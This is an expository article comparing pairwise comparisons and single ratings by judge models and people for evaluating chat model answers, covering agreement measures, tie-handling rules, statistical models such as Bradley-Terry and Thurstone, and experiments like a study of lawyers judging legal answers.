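# Pairwise comparison and single ratings of chat model answers: which agrees better with human annotators

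## The two formats and the measures of agreement

A chat model is a language model that answers a user's requests in conversation. Developers and researchers have a judge evaluate its answers in one of two formats. In a single rating, the judge sees one answer and scores it on a fixed scale, usually from 1 to 5. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. The judge can be a person or a judge model, which is a language model used to evaluate another model's answers.

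*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) repeats an earlier finding that judge models agree more closely with people in pairwise comparisons than in single ratings. This is hard to check from published numbers, because studies of single ratings tend to report agreement as a correlation and studies of comparisons tend to report it as a percentage.

### Why open-ended answers need a judge

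A program can mark a multiple-choice test by matching letters, but much of what people ask chat models has no answer key. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a prompt that asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Many different posts would meet this request. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an answer shares with a reference text, and a good post may share very few, so somebody has to read the post to judge it.

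Judge models were introduced to replace human annotators, who read slowly and have to be paid. Zheng and colleagues, for example, paid their annotators, mostly graduate students, about $35 an hour, and then tested whether GPT-4 could do the same work. Agreement with human annotators is therefore the natural first test of a judge model, as Gu and colleagues point out.

A judge model can score consistently and still disagree with people, so its consistency is a poor substitute for testing its agreement with human annotators. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two open models score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the identical score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, yet its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average of nine human annotators. Both judges were small and already old by 2026, and a tiny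 chat model had written the answers, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current judges.

Agreement among judge models does not show that they agree with humans either. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) cites an analysis in which twelve models judged the answer pairs from 1,460 votes on Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous answers. When all twelve models picked the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Some of that disagreement must come from the voters, since each vote is one person's opinion.

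### Single rating and pairwise comparison as inputs and outputs

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, trained open judge models for both formats and wrote each format as a function. With slightly changed symbols, and with a tie added, the single rating is

$$(x, y, a, e) \mapsto (v, s), \qquad s \in \{1,2,3,4,5\}$$

and the pairwise comparison is

$$(x, y_A, y_B, a, e) \mapsto (v, w), \qquad w \in \{A, B, \text{tie}\}.$$

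Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is an answer. The judge's input may also include a reference answer $a$, which is an exemplary solution, and a rubric $e$, which is a set of written criteria. The judge returns a short explanation $v$ and either a score $s$ or a verdict $w$.

For single ratings, the rubric used by Kim and colleagues states a criterion and describes what each score from 1 to 5 means. For comparisons, they keep the criterion but drop the score descriptions, because a comparison doesn't assign scores. An experiment that switches between these formats therefore also changes the instructions slightly.

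Both formats come in several versions. Gu and colleagues list rating scales of 1–3, 1–5 and 1–10, and continuous scales from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. In a pairwise comparison, the judge may have two options (A or B), three (A, B or a tie) or four (A, B, both good or both bad). Only the four-option version gives some information about absolute quality.

In a comparison, judge models can also favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, a tendency known as position bias. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran each comparison twice with the answers swapped, recorded a win only if the same answer won both times, and counted contradictory verdicts as a tie. Some ties in the published figures thus come from this procedure rather than from a judge calling a tie. Comparisons also require more judgements than single ratings. If ten chat models answer one prompt, rating each answer takes ten judgements,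 while comparing every pair takes 45, or 90 with swapping.

In an invented example, the prompt is "Why do we always see the same side of the Moon?" Answer A is "The Moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to go round the Earth, so the same half always faces us." Answer B repeats that sentence and adds, "The Earth's gravity slowed the Moon's spin until the two periods matched."

A judge who rates answer A alone might give it 4 out of 5, commenting that it is correct but doesn't explain why the periods match. The same judge might also give answer B a 4 when rating it alone, because it is correct and gives a cause but is vague about how gravity slows a spin. Shown both answers at once, the judge easily picks B, because it contains everything in A and also gives the cause. The three judgments are compatible because the difference between the answers is smaller than one step of the scale.

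### Derived preferences

Two single ratings can be turned into a derived preference, in which the answer with the higher score wins and equal scores are a tie. This lets researchers compare single ratings with human votes. The two Moon answers received equal ratings, so their derived preference is a tie, although B won the direct comparison.

Rankings can be converted into pairwise comparisons in the same way. For *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two researchers ranked four research proposals at a time, with ties allowed. Each ranking yielded six pairwise outcomes that could be compared with a judge model's verdicts.

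A single pairwise verdict cannot be converted back into scores. On a five-point scale, ten different pairs of scores fit the verdict that B beats A, including 1 against 2, 4 against 5 and 1 against 5. The verdict therefore doesn't show whether both answers were poor or excellent, or how much better B was. The two answers may even have equal scores, as in the Moon example. A scale can be reconstructed from many comparisons over a connected set of answers, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a strength that accounts for its wins and losses. On one dataset in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), strengths computed from people's comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.85 with experts' direct ratings, so the two human formats largely agreed on the order but were not interchangeable.

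### Pearson correlation and rank correlation

Suppose people rate five answers, and a judge model rates the same five:

| Answer | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge model | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Pearson correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that tells how nearly two sets of scores lie on a straight line. With $h_i$ for the people's score on answer $i$, $m_i$ for the judge's, and bars for the means,

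$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2 \; \sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}.$$

The people's mean is 3 and the judge's is 3.8. The products in the numerator add up to 5. The squared deviations add up to 10 for the people and 2.8 for the judge, so $r = 5/\sqrt{28} \approx 0.94$.

Despite that apparent near-perfect agreement, the judge gave the worst answer a 3 and scored 0.8 points too high on average. The correlation misses this error because subtracting the means removes any constant offset, and dividing by the spread removes any stretching of the scale. Researchers who care about the scores themselves therefore report the mean signed difference, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (m_i - h_i)$, next to the correlation. In Tiwari's experiment, LLaMA-3-8B scored 23 points too high on the 100-point scale. An offset is harmless for some purposes. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark,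 notes that a constant offset doesn't change the ranking of chat models, because the same panel of judges scores every model.

Rank correlation depends only on order. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) defines Spearman correlation as the Pearson formula applied to ranks. Tied items share the average of their ranks, so the judge's ranks in the example are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 5, and the Spearman correlation is about 0.95. If a judge puts every answer in the same order as the human annotators but its scores don't rise linearly with theirs, Spearman correlation is exactly 1 while Pearson correlation is below 1.

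Kendall's version works through all pairs of items. Call a pair concordant if people and judge order it the same way, and discordant if they order it in opposite ways. Let $C$ and $D$ be the numbers of such pairs, $T_h$ the number that only the people tie, and $T_m$ the number that only the judge ties. The variant that allows for ties is

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_h)(C+D+T_m)}}.$$

In the example $C=8$, $D=0$, $T_h=0$ and $T_m=2$, so $\tau_b = 8/\sqrt{80} \approx 0.89$.

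All of these correlations are undefined when one side gives every item the same score, because there is then no variation to correlate. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) showed that this can distort results in machine translation, where researchers often compute a correlation for each source sentence and average the results, leaving out sentences where the correlation is undefined. Rounding one metric's scores into a few coarse buckets raised its average correlation by a large margin, because hard sentences then received constant scores and dropped out of the average. The same effect can inflate the average correlation of a judge model that gives nearly every answer a 4.

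### Pairwise accuracy and the rules for ties

Pairwise accuracy is the share of answer pairs on which a judge picks the answer that people preferred. Five answers make ten pairs. The judge in the example orders eight of them as the people do, reverses none, and ties two (the 1st answer with the 2nd, and the 3rd with the 4th). Its accuracy depends on what those two ties are worth:

- Count a tie as an error, since the people saw a difference, and accuracy is 8 out of 10, or 80%.
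- Count a tie as half right, which is what a coin toss would earn on average, and it is 9 out of 10, or 90%.
- Leave out the pairs that the judge tied, and it is 8 out of 8, or 100%.

Agreement calculated without ties measures how reliable the judge is when it picks a winner. However, a judge can raise this figure by calling every difficult pair a tie.

People tie answers too, often when they rate on a short scale. In *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024) an average of 56% of pairs were ties in the human ratings. Deutsch and colleagues proposed to treat a tie as a third possible verdict that the judge can get right or wrong:

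$$\text{acc}_{eq} = \frac{C + T_{hm}}{C + D + T_h + T_m + T_{hm}},$$

where $T_{hm}$ counts the pairs that both sides tie. They illustrate it with six translations that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 and gets one pair of fifteen wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and misses all six human ties. Kendall's $\tau_b$ is almost the same for both, 0.78 and 0.77, while the accuracies are 93% and 60%.

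This rule disadvantages judges that give very fine-grained scores, because such scores are rarely equal. Deutsch and colleagues found that metrics with decimal scores produced ties on about 1% of English–German pairs, while a GPT-4 prompt produced ties on 70%. Their remedy, tie calibration, treats two scores as equal if they differ by less than a threshold, which is chosen to maximize accuracy on the data at hand. *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* applies the same procedure to chat model answers. Calibrated ties can be inconsistent with one another. With a threshold of 1.5, a score of 2 ties with both 1 and 3, but 3 beats 1. A threshold chosen on one year's Chinese–English data also did not carry over to the next year's, probably because the later data had far more ties.

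Whether ties are counted can decide which format looks better. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with human votes on the first turn of MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. With ties counted as a third verdict, pairwise comparisons agreed with people 66% of the time and preferences derived from single ratings 60%. Without ties, both figures were 85%. Dropping the ties left 64% of the votes for pairwise comparisons and 58% for single ratings, so the 85% for single ratings is based on a smaller share of the votes.

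How ties are counted can also change which judge looks better. Kim and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on the Auto-J Eval benchmark. Claude led by 61% to 53% with ties included, and the two were level at 83% without them. The judging method also differed between these figures. With ties included, equal single ratings counted as a tie and comparisons settled the remaining pairs, whereas the figures without ties came from comparisons alone. More recent judges show a similar jump. In *MindTailor* (2026), two judge models gave the same verdict on 66% of items with ties included, and on 82% of those where neither called a tie.

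Part of the jump in agreement is due to chance, since a random guess is right a third of the time with three possible verdicts and half the time with two. The chance rate also changes when some verdicts are more common than others. *Ideation Arena* (2026) reports 52% agreement by random guessing on its criterion with the most ties, where experts called 19% of pairs a tie.

A judge can rarely reach 100% agreement with human annotators, because people disagree among themselves. Two annotators in Zheng and colleagues' data agreed on 63% of votes with ties and on 81% without. GPT-4's 85% is above the 81% human figure, which is possible because a judge that sides with the majority can match individual people more often than they match each other. In the paper's example, three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three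 people.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement between two judges for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}.$$

$P_o$ is the observed share of identical labels, and $p_{1k}$ and $p_{2k}$ are the shares of items that each judge labels $k$. A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

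For the five ratings, the judge matches the people exactly on two answers, so $P_o = 0.4$. The people use each score once, so $P_e = 0.2$ and kappa is $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$. Most readers would call this kappa weak, although the same ten numbers gave a Pearson correlation of 0.94. Unweighted kappa counts a 4 in place of a 3 as just as wrong as a 5 in place of a 1, while weighted versions count near misses as partial agreement.

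*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior et al., 2025) used correlation and then kappa to test 54 judge models that scored answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference answer. Thirty-six models reached a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average score of three annotators. Nine of those then failed a test of whether their kappa with individual annotators was as high as the annotators' kappa with each other.

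Kappa also applies to pairwise verdicts, where it depends on how often each label occurs. Suppose an analyst lists the ten pairs from the example with the people's favourite always in place A. The people's label is then always A, and the judge's is A eight times and a tie twice. Observed and chance agreement are both 0.8, so kappa is 0. If the analyst instead puts the favourite in place B for half of the pairs, with one tie in each half, chance agreement falls to 0.4 and kappa rises to 0.67, although the judge's preferences are the same. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) warns of this effect in data where one chat model wins most of the comparisons.

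Raw percentages can hide differences in chance agreement. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that GPT-5 agreed with the majority of three experts on 75.3% of preferences and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 73.9%, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement was about 56% for GPT-5 and 64% for Gemini. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, finds raw agreement with experts between 66% and 96% across 13 studies and separately covers ten studies that report kappa.

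### Answer level and system level

Everything so far has been at the answer level, meaning it concerned individual answers. Agreement at the system level is measured by averaging the scores or counting the wins of each chat model, then checking whether the judge and people rank the models in the same order. Averaging tends to cancel random errors on single answers, but it does not remove a systematic preference for one model's style.

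In November 2026, Han and Kim measured agreement at both the answer level and the system level on the same data. Five current judge models re-judged 4,000 Arena votes on nine chat models. At the answer level, the median kappa was 0.22. At the system level, Kendall's correlation with the human ranking ranged from 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Low agreement on individual answers can therefore occur with either a nearly correct ranking or a poor one.

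Ties count differently in those figures. Han and Kim had removed all human ties from the sample, so each of the judges' ties, between 12% and 22% of verdicts, counted as a disagreement in the kappa. In the ranking, the same ties counted as half a win for each side. This difference alone lowers the answer-level kappa relative to the ranking figure.

The level at which agreement is measured also affects the choice of judge. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) ranked judge models by their agreement with people, first on single answers and then on system rankings, using the same prompts and chat models both times. The two orders differed substantially.

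### Why 0.68 and 85% cannot be compared

Two results for GPT-4 show the problem. Kim and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.68 between its single ratings and people's on FLASK, a set of 200 prompts with detailed rubrics. Zheng and colleagues found that its pairwise comparisons matched people's votes 85% of the time without ties. It is tempting to read 85 as better than 68. But a correlation of 0 and an accuracy of 50% both stand for a judge that knows nothing, and between there and perfect agreement no fixed exchange rate connects the two. Three invented judges of the five answers that people rated 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 make this concrete:

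| Judge's scores | Pearson correlation | Accuracy, tie = error | Accuracy, tie = half | Accuracy, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 0.94 | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 1, 2, 5, 3, 4 | 0.70 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 5 | 0.71 | 40% | 70% | 100% |

The last two judges have nearly the same correlation, but one is 40 points more accurate than the other under one rule and 20 points less accurate under the other rule. The first two have the same accuracy under the strict rule, but their correlations are 0.94 and 0.70. The two GPT-4 results also come from different prompts, chat models and annotators, and any of these differences could change either number.

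A fair comparison must evaluate both formats with the same measure on the same answers. Researchers usually convert the single ratings into derived preferences and compute each format's accuracy against the same human votes, with one stated rule for ties. With enough pairwise comparisons, they can also compute a strength for each answer or chat model and correlate the strengths with people's scores.

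## Statistical models of ratings and comparisons

Even on the same answers and with the same measure of agreement, the two formats can lead to different results. A simple model of how a judge arrives at a rating shows why. Suppose that answer $i$ has a true quality $q_i$, for instance the average opinion of a very large group of readers. Rater $r$ perceives this quality with some random noise $\varepsilon_{ri}$, adds a personal leniency $b_r$, which is negative for a harsh rater, and rounds the result to the nearest point on the scale:

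$$\text{rating}_{ri} = \text{round}(q_i + b_r + \varepsilon_{ri}).$$

### Leniency

Take two answers with qualities of 4 and 3.5. A harsh rater with a leniency of -1 rates the better answer, and a rater with a leniency of 0 rates the other. Without noise, their ratings before rounding are 3 and 3.5, so the worse answer comes out ahead. If the harsh rater compares both answers, the leniency cancels:

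$$(4 - 1) - (3.5 - 1) = 0.5.$$

A rater's harshness cancels out when the same rater judges both answers, which a comparison guarantees. But a harsh rater who scored the two answers separately, at 3 and 2.5 before rounding, would also have given the correct preference. Differences in leniency are therefore a strong argument for pairwise comparison when many people each rate a few answers, but a weak one when a single judge model rates every answer.

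Researchers can try to correct for leniency, but it is rarely constant. In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, Wang and Shah (2018) describe a reviewer whose scores of 0.2 and 0.3 correspond to another reviewer's 0.1 and 0.9. They also quote the program chair of a 2012 machine learning conference, who tried normalizing the reviewers' scores and found that it mostly did harm.

Wang and Shah proved that scores can contain useful information beyond the order in which each rater puts the items, although many researchers trust only that order. In their simplest case, two raters score one item each, assigned at random, and each may distort the scale in any way that preserves order. Neither rater sees both items, so their orders contain no information about which is better. A randomized rule still finds the better item more often than a coin toss would. It picks the item with the higher score with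 probability $(1+w)/2$, where $w$ grows with the difference $D$ between the scores, for example $w = D/(1+D)$.

In the example above, if the harsh rater gets the better answer, the scores are 3 and 3.5, and the rule picks the better answer with a probability of 33%. If the harsh rater gets the worse answer, the scores are 4 and 2.5, and the probability is 80%. The average is 57%, compared with 50% for always picking the higher score. The rule works because the scores are further apart when the difference in leniency adds to the difference in quality than when it works against it. The gain can be tiny, though, and the proof assumes that reviewers' scores match how they would rank the items. Wang and Shah expect this of careful peer review but not of quick crowdsourced tasks.

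### Rounding and ties

A rater with no leniency and no noise gives two answers with qualities of 3.6 and 4.4 the same rating, because both round to 4, but would pick the better one in a comparison. A second rater with a leniency of 0.2 perceives the qualities as 3.8 and 4.6 and rates the answers 4 and 5. Differences in leniency can therefore also help, by revealing gaps that rounding hides.

Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, calculated how many raters it takes to recover a full ranking from yes-or-no ratings. In their model, all raters agree on the order of the items and make no random errors, but each has a different, unknown threshold for saying yes. A rater separates two items only if that threshold falls between them. A near-perfect ranking of $n$ items takes on the order of $n^2$ raters, but only on the order of $n \log n$ comparisons.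 For 100 items, if qualities and thresholds follow the same distribution, the formula implies that 10,000 raters still leave about one neighbouring pair unordered. A sorting algorithm can order all 100 with fewer than 700 comparisons. Yes-or-no ratings are an extreme case, since a rater with a five-point scale has four thresholds instead of one.

A judge model that gives an answer the same score on every run resembles a single rater with fixed thresholds, so repeating its ratings won't break ties. If its estimate of an answer's quality varies from run to run, repetition helps, because an answer at 4.4 will get a 5 more often than an answer at 3.6. Researchers can also calculate finer scores from the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible score.

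Judge models often use only a few points of the scale, which produces many ties. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, reanalysed 480 answers that GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from 2025, had scored from 0 to 1. The model gave 61% of them exactly 0.85. Its scores had a Pearson correlation of only 0.39 with those of GPT-5, which stood in for human annotators, but when two answers had different scores, its order matched GPT-5's 73.6% of the time. Sood's conclusion that the judge is better at comparing than at measuring doesn't follow, because both figures come from the same single ratings, and the 73.6% falls to 64.1% once ties count as half right.

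A stronger judge's scores may even produce more ties. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, two judge models assessed descriptions of a simulated landing craft. The stronger model ranked the descriptions more accurately than the weaker one but scored them less accurately. It gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so about half of the preferences derived from its scores were ties, compared with 2.7% when it ranked a group directly.

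### Averages of ratings

Averaging over many answers reduces noise, but it does not always remove the effect of rounding. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) proved that average ratings can reverse the order of two systems. Suppose every answer from system X has a quality of 3.4, which rounds to a rating of 3. Half of system Y's answers have a quality of 2.6 and half have 3.6, which round to 3 and 4. X has the higher average quality (3.4 versus 3.1), but Y has the higher average rating (3.5 versus 3).

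This can happen only if the true averages are less than one point apart, which is common when a new system improves slightly on an old one. The qualities must also fall at unfavorable positions between the scale points. If the qualities vary smoothly over several points, or if the raters are noisy, rounding up and rounding down nearly balance out for both systems. The proof shows that averaging can fail but does not estimate how often this happens.

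Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also object that averaging ratings treats all steps of the scale as equal, even though a rater may see a bigger jump from 1 to 2 than from 2 to 3. They cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers made this assumption and only one justified it.

Another objection to single ratings is that raters use different parts of the scale, for example 0 to 10 and 90 to 100. This doesn't affect the difference between two systems' averages if both raters rate both systems, because each average then contains the same mix of harsh and lenient scores. Unequal spread is a more serious problem. If one rater's scores range from 0 to 100 and another's from 45 to 55, the first rater dominates the average. Neither problem arises when a single judge model gives all the ratings.

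Ethayarajh and Jurafsky don't recommend comparing single answers either, because a system can win most comparisons and still be the worse choice if it sometimes fails catastrophically. They propose that annotators read several outputs from each system and then estimate the probability that one system is better. In their 2022 experiment, 90 annotators judged stories by human writers and by four sizes of GPT-3. The probability estimates produced all five results that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected, such as a preference for larger models, while average ratings produced two.

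However, the annotators estimated the probabilities after reading five stories per writer but rated only the first. The ratings were also higher for the larger model in all three comparisons between neighbouring sizes of GPT-3, although two of the differences were not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against ratings, and it didn't include pairwise comparisons of single answers.

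### From a quality gap to a win probability

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed the law of comparative judgment, which treats each perceived quality as a random draw around the true one. Answer A wins if its perceived quality is higher at that moment. With normally distributed noise,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{q_A - q_B}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in the difference. This is the simplest version of the law, known as Case V, in which $\sigma$ is the same for every pair. Leniency is absent from the formula because it cancels.

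The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, uses a logistic curve instead. With $\theta$ for an answer's strength,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}.$$

A gap of 1 gives A a 73% chance of winning. The two models are hard to tell apart in practice, as a Thurstone model with $\sigma = 1.6$ shows:

| Gap | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone, $\sigma = 1.6$ |
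|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 62% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 95% | 97% |

The gap between two answers in a Bradley-Terry model depends on the judges' noise, so the same two answers are further apart for consistent judges than for erratic ones. A gap of 1 is therefore not equivalent to one point on a five-point rating scale.

Researchers mostly use the model to estimate strengths from verdicts, choosing the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. If A wins 30 of 40 comparisons with B, the odds are 3 to 1 and the estimated gap in strength is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. The model also links results across pairs. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, it predicts that A beats C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even if no judge has compared A with C.

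Position bias effectively adds a constant to the gap between two answers, so unlike leniency, it doesn't cancel in a comparison. If the constant is 0.5, the first of two equally good answers wins 62% of the time. Judging the pair in both orders brings each answer's average win rate back to 50%.

### What a win leaves out

A comparison without ties carries at most one bit of information. A tie option raises the limit to about 1.6 bits, and a five-point rating can carry up to 2.3. Judges reach these limits only if they use all the options equally often and without noise.

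Even many comparisons don't show whether any of the answers is good. Adding 10 to every strength in the Bradley-Terry model leaves all the win probabilities unchanged, so the best of 20 answers may still be poor. Sood points out that wins are not enough when a developer needs an absolute guarantee, such as a safety threshold. One remedy is to put ratings and comparisons on one scale, which Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) do in *The Benefits of Diversity* by modeling a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary reference item.

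Some preferences don't fit on a single scale. Suppose three people rank three answers, one as A, B, C, another as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same strength and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, although the preferred answer in each pair actually wins 67% of the votes. Average ratings can't represent such a cycle either, and a single judge model can produce one without disagreement between people.

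Comparing every pair of systems also takes many judgments. For $n$ systems there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 20 systems need 190 comparisons per prompt, against 20 ratings. But researchers can leave most pairs out. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, showed that the error depends on how the chosen pairs connect the items. For a fixed number of comparisons, comparing every item with one common item, which takes only 19 different pairs for 20 systems, gives an error that grows with the number of items at the same rate as comparing all pairs. A chain in which each item is compared only with its neighbours gives a larger error, because errors accumulate along it.

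When some pairs are missing, the Bradley-Terry model does slightly better than counting wins because it accounts for the strength of the opponents. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites a 2024 study of several judge models that found this gain, and almost no difference when all pairs were available.

### When comparing beats scoring

Comparing items directly can give a more accurate order than scoring them, even though scores can be converted into an order and not the other way round. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) rejects the argument that scoring must always be at least as good, because it assumes that people compare two items by scoring both in their heads and subtracting. In six of the seven crowdsourced tasks in the longer 2015 paper by Shah and colleagues, workers made fewer errors when they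 compared items directly than when the researchers derived the order from the workers' numeric answers.

Their theory starts from a budget of $n$ judgements about $d$ items. A score equals the quality plus normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$, without leniency or rounding. A comparison follows Thurstone's model with noise $\sigma_o$. For scoring, the best possible method has a worst-case squared error per item of $d\sigma_c^2/n$. For comparing, the error lies between

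$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n}, \qquad \kappa = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\right),$$

where the qualities range from $-B$ to $B$. Both errors depend on $d/n$ in the same way, so the number of items and the number of judgements drop out. Comparing is better if its noise is low enough relative to the noise in scoring.

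The bounds are too far apart to determine how low that is. With $B = \sigma_o = 1$, comparing is guaranteed to be better only if a score is about 100 times as noisy as a comparison, and scoring is guaranteed to be better only if a score is less than 1/200 as noisy as a comparison. Shah and colleagues therefore advise researchers to collect a few judgements of each kind on items with known answers and measure the noise directly.

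A standard large-sample calculation gives a more usable threshold for items of nearly equal quality. One comparison then provides $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the information in a numeric measurement of the gap with the same noise. If the comparisons cover all pairs evenly, the variance of the estimated gap between two items is

$$\frac{\pi(d-1)\,\sigma_o^2}{2n} \text{ for comparing} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2d\,\sigma_c^2}{n} \text{ for scoring.}$$

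With many items, comparing is better than scoring if $\sigma_o$ is less than about 1.13 times $\sigma_c$. A judge who compared answers by subtracting two independent scores would have a $\sigma_o$ of 1.41 times $\sigma_c$ and would do better to report the scores. If a comparison costs twice as much as a score, the threshold drops to 0.8 times $\sigma_c$. This calculation ignores leniency and rounding, which would both shift the balance towards comparing.

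Simulations can show how annotation costs matter, but not how noisy real judges are. Fageot and colleagues simulated judgements of 100 items and found almost no difference between the formats at equal cost, though comparisons did slightly better. This is unsurprising, because they gave both formats similar noise. In another simulation, a comparison cost as much as eight ratings, and errors on the best items counted most. The best strategy was to rate first and then compare the apparent leaders. At the largest budget, this strategy raised a weighted correlation with the true qualities from about 0.6 for either format alone to over 0.9. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023) simulated biased and noisy annotators and found that comparisons reduced both kinds of error. However, they tested comparisons against a majority vote on labels, which discards more information than an average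 rating.

### Predictions for judge models

According to these models, comparisons should help most when different raters judge different answers, when scores cluster on a few values, and when the answers differ moderately in quality. Both formats identify the better answer when the gap is large, and both become unreliable when it is so small that noise outweighs the difference. Consistent with this, *Ordinal Credit Assignment* found every format close to chance on near-ties.

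When a single model judges all the answers, any constant leniency cancels out, which leaves ties and noise as explanations for the advantage of comparisons. If ties alone explained it, the advantage should disappear on pairs where neither format gives a tie. The 2023 figures from Zheng and colleagues are consistent with this, since GPT-4's six-point lead for comparisons disappeared when they excluded ties. However, excluding ties meant that the two formats were tested on different shares of the votes.

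Apart from how it handles ties, pairwise comparison can have an advantage only if it is less noisy than rating, and theory can't establish whether it is. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) estimated the noise for one judge model and reports 4.5 times less in comparisons than in scores, which would easily be enough to favour comparing. But the scores were almost unrelated to the experts' judgements, so the estimate of their noise is very uncertain. The comparisons were also right only 55% of the time on the closest pairs.

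The models also assume that a judge perceives the same quality in both formats. But seeing a second answer may draw the judge's attention to length or tone, so that it compares the answers on a different quality from the one it would have rated. More comparisons would not correct that error, and only an experiment can detect it.

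## Experiments in which people use both formats

When people judge the same material in both formats, researchers can measure how closely annotators agree with one another, how often they recover an order the researchers already know, and how long they take. Researchers often treat all three as signs that one format is better, although annotators who agree may share the same mistake, and a format may be quick because people read less carefully when they use it.

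### Recovery of a known order

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged answers to 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause or drafting questions for a first client interview.

Yang and colleagues generated answers at three quality levels to get a standard that depended on neither format. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level on six dimensions, including precision, completeness and nuance, and generated 50 versions for each task and level. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three or compared all three pairs without a tie option. The lawyers switched formats from one task to the next and produced 1,539 scores and 1,530 comparisons in total.

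The scores came from rubrics rather than ratings from 1 to 5. Each task had its own rubric, a checklist of 2 to 26 criteria that added points for good features and subtracted them for flaws such as made-up facts or irrelevant material. The experiment therefore compares pairwise comparison with checklist scoring and doesn't show how well the lawyers would have done with a single overall rating.

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
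|---|---|---|
| Win rate of the higher-level answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Mean Spearman correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The win rate is the share of pairs in which a lawyer preferred the higher-level answer or gave it the higher score, with equal scores counted as half. The difference of 12.7 points has a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 18.6. For the correlation, Yang and colleagues combined all the lawyers' judgments on each task before checking the order of the three levels. They used Bradley-Terry strengths for the comparisons and averages for the scores.

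Combining the lawyers' judgments makes the gap between the formats look much larger. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer has a 67% chance of picking the better answer, the majority picks it about 93% of the time. If each has a 54% chance, the majority picks it only about 64% of the time. The correlations therefore show what a large panel can achieve, while the win rates are a better guide to a single lawyer's judgment.

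The rubrics did poorly because few criteria separated the three levels. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on one criterion at a time, both answers earned the same number of points in about three quarters of cases. Differences in leniency between lawyers don't explain the weak result, because every lawyer who scored a task scored all three levels. Other rubrics might have done better.

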